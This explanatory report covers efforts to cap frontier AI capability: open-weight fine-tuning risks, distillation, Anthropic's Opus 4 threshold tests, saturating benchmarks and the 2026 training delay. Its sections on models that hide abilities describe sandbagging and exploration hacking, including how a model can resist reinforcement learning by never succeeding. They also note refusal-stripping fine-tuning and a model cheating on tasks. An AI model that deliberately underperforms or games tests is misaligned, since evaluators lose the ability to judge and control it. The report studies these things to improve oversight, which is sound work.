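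Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker modifying an open-weight model with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could collect specialised data but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers played the attacker, using OpenAI's best methods.

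The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology using a web browser, and another on cybersecurity contests in which an agent must break into a practice system.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with those of an internal version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High capability level in its safety policy. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

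In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Human experts were still clearly better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned model also scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

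On one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts, so its refusals had revealed little about its ability.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The other consideration was that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

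The comparison with rival models was slightly uneven because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models, so it understated what an attacker could already do with them. Even a fair comparison would set no lasting limit on capability. If each new open model is allowed to score three points higher than the best one available, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points, although each developer could truthfully report that its own release had added very little.

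The study also included evidence about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other collections of biology texts. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same training to stop them from refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred after such a cut, so a model can learn it by reading and does not need to deduce it.

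### What has changed since gpt-oss

These results are for models from August 2025. An attacker today would start with something like K3.1 Pro, which matches a closed model from June 2026 on AISI's ranges without any fine-tuning. Moonshot compared two versions it had trained itself, and AISI tested the released version, so neither measured how much hacking skill a determined group could add by fine-tuning it.

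The size of the new models gives some protection against training removed knowledge back in. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and training would need more. That rules out hobbyists, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, and some of them could rent the chips.

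Worst-case tests may also become less reliable. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model does successfully, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model deliberately fails. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform deliberately on biology and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the abilities in a biology set-up modelled on OpenAI's. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers restored them quickly.

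There is no evidence that gpt-oss held back in this way, and Jang and colleagues had to train their models to do it. They found that monitoring could detect the behaviour, but also that leading models can reason about suppressing their own exploration when they know enough about their training. A company that relied on reinforcement learning alone could therefore publish a model with hidden abilities that an outsider might recover by a simpler method.

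### Learning from a closed model's answers

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, customers can pass on some of the model's abilities by training other models on its answers. Companies train their closed models to refuse dangerous questions, and they use filters to block dangerous answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these safeguards also keep the abilities from spreading.

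They asked a safeguarded closed model only harmless questions, from a field close to the dangerous one, and fine-tuned an open model on the answers. They then tested the open model on eight tasks about chemical weapons. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the fine-tuning had closed:

share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open model's score before fine-tuning, F is its score afterwards, and S is the closed model's score without its safeguards. If the open model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards, and the closed model scored 70, the share would be 20/50, or 40%.

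The share was about 39% in the main experiment, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the open model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the closed one. The safeguards had nothing to block, because no single question or answer was dangerous. They still made some difference, since training on openly harmful answers would have worked better. Answers from more distant fields, such as general science and engineering, helped much less.

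The scores are an imperfect measure of real danger. An older grading method, which counted technical keywords, detected only 10.5% of the mistakes that the researchers had inserted in good answers. Their new method, in which an AI model compares answers part by part, detected 50.9% and agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons. But it missed the rest, and one mistake can make a chemical procedure useless. The experiment is good evidence that ability moved from one model to the other, but weaker evidence of what a person could do with the result.

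The share also grew with the strength of the closed model and the number of answers. This makes it hard to set a ceiling for an open model at release, because fine-tuning on answers from later closed models will work better. Someone could fine-tune an open model from 2025 on answers from a hosted model of 2027 and get abilities that no test in 2025 could have drawn out.

Developers use distillation on a much larger scale to train general-purpose models. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was so weak at exploits. If Fable's safeguards blocked answers about hacking, those answers would have been missing from K3's training data. On this view, the safeguards kept one skill from spreading, but only briefly. K3.1 Pro had it about three months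 later, mainly from programming data and reinforcement learning.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

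American companies also use Chinese models to train their own. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model, Inkling. When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer can't block them for requesting too many answers, so the model's abilities can pass into other models without the developer noticing.

### A release cannot be revised

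A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond when someone finds a way past the model's limits. Hadley (2026) observes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the company can update, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it for what. When the US government objected to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic could switch them off for every customer. The ceiling on a hosted model only has to last until the developer can repair it, provided the developer notices the failure and nobody steals the weights.

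The developer of an open-weight model has to get the ceiling right before the release. It must hold against every kind of fine-tuning that anyone will try for as long as copies exist, including methods that nobody has invented yet. In the earlier notation, where P(w, s) is the success rate of weights w in set-up s, the highest possible result is

max over w′ and s of P(w′, s)

where w′ is any set of weights that someone can reach by training further from the published ones. The developer's tests cover a few values of w′. Cheaper chips and better training methods add more every year.

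A single success can also be enough, because that group could publish its version for everyone else to download. If 300 groups each had an independent 1% chance of restoring a missing ability, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%. People already post open models online with their refusals removed, so Kaunismaa and colleagues did not have to remove refusals from the ones they used.

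O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a model with no dangerous biology in its weights and give approved researchers access to a database that supplies the missing knowledge. The open-book test, in which filtering failed as a safeguard for open models, suggests that this would work. If a researcher misused the database, the company could close their account. The publisher of an open model can't withdraw access this way. Moonshot could filter its next model more strictly, but people who have downloaded K3.1 Pro can keep using and training it.

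## Capability thresholds that depend on tests: Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and what followed

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can test it before release and choose safeguards to match the results. By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies describing how they would do this. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger protections in its policy for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them.

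### How a threshold works

The company that sells Heron, the invented model that repairs payroll software, might worry that thieves could use it to divert wages. It could define the dangerous ability as helping someone without expert skills break into an ordinary payroll system. To test for that ability, it could build twenty imitation systems and classify a model as dangerous if it can break into ten. Thieves may have better tools than the testers, so the company would leave a safety margin by acting once Heron broke into five. The company might then check every customer's identity and block requests that look like theft.

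*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a well-made rule of this kind as one that pairs a level of measured risk with the level of safeguards required once the risk reaches it. If the company can't provide those safeguards, it should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

Only that last step limits capability. As long as its safeguards are good enough, the company may keep improving Heron, even to the point where it can break into all twenty systems. Most company thresholds likewise set the protection a model needs at a given level of capability and allow capability to keep rising.

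Anthropic's policy in 2025 used numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company also had to apply the ASL-3 protections to any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

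### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, distinguishes two kinds of test. A dangerous model should do well on a rule-out test, so a low score is evidence that the model is not yet dangerous. A rule-in test is harder, and success on it indicates that the model has crossed the threshold. Most were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require experiments with people.

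In the main experiment of that sort, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

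Anthropic divided one average score by the other to get a measure it called uplift, which was 63/25, or about 2.5, for Opus 4. It had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk, so Opus 4 was just within the acceptable range. Anthropic gave each average an uncertainty of 13 points. If the higher average had been four points higher and the lower one four points lower, the uplift would have been 67/21, or about 3.2.

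The trial also had a flaw at the other end of its scale, because it could not produce the result that Anthropic associated with significant risk. The comparison group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Opus 4 would have given an uplift of only 4.

Other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Level that mattered | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× serious | 2.5× |
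| First long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Same | 72% |
| Specialist questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22% | Higher, but so was the previous model |

Biosecurity experts who questioned Claude Opus 4 for three days found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. They also saw critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical error. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any model they had tested.

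Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. It was confident that Opus 4 fell short of ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, and that Sonnet 4 fell short of ASL-3. The mixed results support the modest conclusion about Opus 4. To conclude that the model was dangerous, Anthropic would have had to explain away the critical errors and the low score on specialist questions.

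A few weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, how well such tests measure the real danger. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak substitute for a real attempt, which also requires materials, laboratory skill and persistence. The experts it consulted disagreed about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is.

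Elicitation choices could also change the scores. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but its best answer out of 30 averaged 81%. Anthropic used the lower figure, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That makes sense when answers are hard to verify, but it would understate the risk when an attacker could check them.

### What the stronger protections did

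To prevent misuse, Anthropic added AI models that read conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways past these filters and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. The weights are a large file, so this limit gives staff time to notice someone copying them.

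None of this reduced the model's ability at anything else. Opus 4 went on sale the same day, and its successors were more capable. Anthropic's transparency pages report that it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is a newer label for a similar threshold. Anthropic's models have therefore kept improving for well over a year since the company first concluded that it could not rule out that one had crossed such a threshold.

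Other companies met the same difficulty. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the protections for its High level of biological capability to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Promises to pause

A threshold becomes a ceiling only if the company stops when its safeguards fall short. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with a third version, which dropped the unconditional promise to stop training. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, others would set the pace of development. It now says it will consider a delay if it leads the field and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant,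 and it promises to publish regular risk reports.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the release of a model with High capability. For a model at the next level, Critical, it also requires them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines critical capability levels, and the company may release a model that reaches one to the general public only after an internal body approves the argument that it is safe. None of the three policies, including Anthropic's, names a capability level that the company will never exceed.

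SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve safety policies that existed in late 2025 against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several judged their own risk against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

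A critical post from the time of the Opus 4 release, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, stressed that such plans were voluntary in the United States. California's SB 53 has since given them some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published policy, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep specific promises, but also to avoid making them. Companies can still pause without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model in November 2026.

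### When the best models pass every test

Even a firm promise depends on a test that can distinguish a model below the threshold from one above it. The Opus 4 card already included one test that could no longer do this. The task was to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file, and Anthropic used it to rule out the ability to do software work that takes people two to eight hours. Anthropic could count a success rate below 20% as evidence that a model lacked this ability. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, about a third, and Anthropic stopped using the task for this purpose.

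By spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its suite of short cyber tasks. AISI reported success rates close to 100% on the longest ones, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the six tasks longer than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

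A perfect score gives a lower bound on a model's ability but very little information about the upper bound. If the six tasks were a random sample of eight-hour cyber work, a model that could do only 60% of such work would still pass all six about one time in twenty (0.6^6). A model that could do all of it, and week-long work too, would get the same score.

METR's suite also had problems at about the same time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate how long the rest would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher, writes that she had forecast in January that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with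 a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could only estimate the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR later declined to give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks.

If a company set a threshold at 40 hours, a rule like Anthropic's would require it to protect both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as if they had crossed it, because the intervals for both models include 40. The company would probably have to do the same for every later model. The rule would still produce safeguards, but the test would no longer help the company decide when to strengthen them.

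The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons double every four months, extending a suite from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks keeps it useful for only about four more months.

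METR added longer and harder tasks for its November 2026 update, but Kinniment and colleagues still concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. They found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so human performance is becoming less useful as a yardstick for this kind of work.

### Research skills that need human judges

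Many of the tasks that remain difficult for AI models are ones that a program cannot grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, so it has helped less with choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

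These results suggest that current models still cannot do some of a research scientist's work. But they are weak evidence for a threshold, because human graders are slow and sometimes disagree, and a few tasks cannot represent a whole profession.

A company can instead look at what its models do for its own staff. Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold for autonomy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company tested Opus 4 on research tasks and also surveyed its own researchers, who all agreed that the model did not meet that standard. Their judgement may be more informative than any benchmark, but they work for the company whose product depends on the answer.

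In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that AI might be accelerating progress there by a factor of two. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret it.

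It is also unclear which threshold a doubling would cross. The Opus 4 card set its highest autonomy level at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, gave no figure for it, and said there was no bright line.

Academic journals offer outsiders little help. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best available. Only 21% of full papers on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had turned the reasoning on.

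### Models that hide an ability

These problems arise even when a model tries its best. A model might also underperform deliberately, for instance because it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. A threshold test would then understate the model's capability, and neither a larger budget nor better tools could correct the result.

Researchers study this by training models to hide an ability, so that they know what a test should find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a weaker model. An evaluator who didn't know the password could usually recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on a few correct worked examples. The fine-tuning often also unlocked abilities hidden behind other passwords. When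 the evaluator had no worked examples and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still largely succeeded.

AISI studied a harder case in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of them to perform below their ability under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Some of these models imitated weaker models so well that the second team could not detect them from their answers. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

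That is a serious weakness in catching a deceptive model. It matters less for a capability threshold, because a company that wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs the higher score regardless of what caused the lower one.

Reinforcement learning turned out to be the less dependable method. In one common version, a model makes several attempts at a task, and the training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. The weight given to attempt i is

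Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ the average and σ the spread of scores in the group. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to strengthen. An honest but weak model that succeeds 10% of the time will have at least one success in 57% of groups of eight. A model that lets itself succeed once in 10,000 attempts will have one in about 1,250 groups, and the training barely changes it.

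Jang and colleagues built models in April 2026 that exploited this and withstood reinforcement learning, but not fine-tuning on good examples. Greenblatt's models had only imitated a weaker model, whereas Jang's could reason and deliberately avoided good answers. They performed as well as before on other tasks, and sometimes better.

In the three studies, fine-tuning worked when evaluators had correct examples of the task, and reinforcement learning worked when the model sometimes succeeded by itself. The remaining danger is an ability that the model never shows and that evaluators can't demonstrate because it exceeds their own. A company testing for superhuman skill at AI research could face this problem, while one testing for known laboratory techniques could hire experts to write the examples.

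Hiding seems to leave traces, which offers some protection. Jang and colleagues could detect their models by reading their reasoning, by watching only their actions, or by adding random noise to the weights. The leading models they tested reasoned about holding back more often when they picked up facts about their training indirectly than when a prompt supplied them, but they seldom acted on that reasoning consistently. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar check on GPT-5, in which an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether anything in the model's training could make the results misleading. Checks that rely on a model's written reasoning become less useful if that reasoning stops reflecting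 what the model is doing.

### Working out a safety margin

A safety margin has to cover whatever the test missed, and a growing time horizon makes it possible to express the miss in months. If a test understates the horizon by a factor g, and horizons double every d months, then

hidden progress = d × log₂(g)

If a test gives a horizon of 2 hours and better elicitation would give 14, the test understates the horizon by a factor of 7. If horizons double every four months, the test is 4 × log₂(7), or about 11 months, behind.

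The error changes the decision for a company with a limit of 8 hours. Its test suggests two doublings, or eight months, remain before the limit. In fact, the model is already at 14 hours, and the trend with better elicitation passed 8 hours about three months ago.

To act in time, the company would have to respond to a much lower reading. If L is the limit and the safeguards take m months to prepare, the reading at which it should start is

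trigger = L / (g × 2^(m/d))

With a limit of 8 hours, a hidden factor of 7 and six months of preparation, the trigger is about 24 minutes.

The inputs are uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded even the faster trend. A six-month preparation plan based on the first figure would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth, but the second figure implied 2.4-fold growth.

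A measured horizon can be wrong even when the elicitation is good. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including that factor in the margin lowers the trigger from 24 minutes to about 10. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes for reliable work, so the company would have had to start preparing for an 8-hour limit with that model.

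### Acting on weak evidence

Whether such an early response is sensible depends on what the response costs. Let p be the chance that a model has really crossed the threshold, H the harm that acting would then prevent, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting pays if

p × H > C, or p > C/H

In a hypothetical case where an unprotected dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm, filters that cost $20 million are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A six-month halt in development that costs $1 billion is worth it only if that chance is above 50%. Evidence of a 10% chance would justify the filters but not the halt.

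This partly explains why companies' thresholds require safeguards rather than a halt. It also means that anyone who wants a real ceiling needs either much better tests or a much higher estimate of the harm. Companies and governments may disagree even when they accept the same evidence, because most of the harm from a weapon would fall on people outside the company, while the company would bear most of the cost of a halt.

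Anthropic had further reasons to act early on Opus 4. The closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it, and customers would have been using Opus 4 in the meantime. The company also expected the first version of its protections to have faults, and wanted to find them before a model clearly needed the protections. If further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need the protections, Anthropic could switch them off.

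False alarms still have drawbacks. Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate questions, and the filters use extra computing power on every conversation they check. A virology student whose question is blocked loses more than most customers do. If a company stopped development over a false alarm, its staff and customers might also trust the next warning less.

Some critics think benchmark results already exaggerate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the formula for hidden progress, a factor of 33 means a threshold tied to the benchmark would take effect about 20 months too early. Some of the gap may come from differences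 in how tasks were counted, and employees don't always get the best out of a model.

The same test can understate what a model does with a large budget on a well-defined problem and overstate what it does in an office. Someone breaking into a network can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked, as in an automated test, so a threshold for cyberattacks needs a wide margin for better elicitation. A threshold for automated research needs less margin until models improve at the parts of the job that require human judgement.

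## Slowing the frontier by company decision and by law: Anthropic's 2026 training delay

A company can also decide to slow down regardless of what its tests show. Anthropic did so in November 2026, and its chief executive asked Congress to make the company's competitors slow down too.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it kept doing

Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that pre-training would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it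 if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models that have finished training. This pause has no set end date and will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

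Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use the model during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

Customers could still buy the existing models during the delay, and Anthropic's researchers kept using them to look for better methods. But fewer people were doing that research, because the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. These transfers may slow its capability work more than the six-week delay does.

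Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training one group of models and would have used the chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a modest delay need not frighten shareholders.

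### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

Amodei had first asked the industry to slow down on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

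In the second essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers couldn't make AI safe.

The AI Futures Project disagrees. Its reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

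Much of this dispute depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, far more than America's lead over China, and that a domestic slowdown therefore can't be enough. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much time is needed.

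They also differ on what one company should do alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with a rough calculation that stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely if the chance of one is 80% when Anthropic leads and 60% when someone else does. The argument depends entirely on that 20-point gap, which is the commenter's guess. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes the opposite view in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

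Amodei wants Anthropic to stay at the front because of what he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company for that reason, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He concedes in a footnote that this also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession to argue that the case for leading is weaker if a company could spread good practices from second place, since a leading company also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

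### The limits he wants in law

The federal law Amodei outlines would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies.

The other two parts of the outline concern speed. One would require every company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is longer than Anthropic's own wait, and a government agency could extend it substantially. The other would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super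 Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

According to CyberScoop, Amodei is also open to limiting companies' research compute, but prefers pauses tied to safety because they reward companies for building safer technology. Lifland would rather limit research compute. An auditor can measure compute, but the science of risk assessment is so immature that pauses tied to safety would require the government to make contested judgements about which models are safe.

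In August, the AI Futures Project had itself described a limit on risk as probably the ideal rule, once regulators had time to prepare for it. Its example was a ceiling of about 1% a month on each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies over 18 months, the total chance would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

That is lower than the 75% the project assumed for development at full speed, but still enormous. American aviation rules require that the chance of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per flight-hour. Like the companies' own thresholds, this limit would not hold capability at a fixed level.

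### How models speed up the making of their successors

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare data, so each model helps to build the next. Amodei describes a wide range of such uses. At one end, companies have for years had models write data-filtering code or make the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

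The loop is already partly running. Constantin reports that a few weeks before the essay, Anthropic announced it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that METR thought the speedup might be about twofold. The day before the essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

In an invented example, the first model takes six months to develop, and each new model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The next three models take 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, and the seventh takes about 16 days. In reality, good ideas may become harder to find, and experiments need chips as well as researchers, so progress may speed up less than this or not at all. If it does speed up, though, people will have less time to study each successive model before it helps make the next one.

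A waiting period restores some of that time. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that even a 14-day wait prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving its successor.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

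The main assumption behind this figure is that research doesn't stop. When pre-training begins in January, Anthropic can use every improvement its researchers found in the meantime, so the resulting model should be better than one begun in November. What the company loses is the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers. If the new model would make research a times as fast as the current one does, a delay of w days loses

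lost progress = w × (1 − 1/a)

measured in days of work at the faster speed. With w at 42 days, a model that speeds up research by 5% to 8% gives a loss of 2 to 3 days. This formula is much simpler than the project's model, but it shows how six weeks could shrink so far. It also shows how much depends on a. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss would be 21 days.

A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model of progress to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI). The table combines its medians with Lifland's.

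| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

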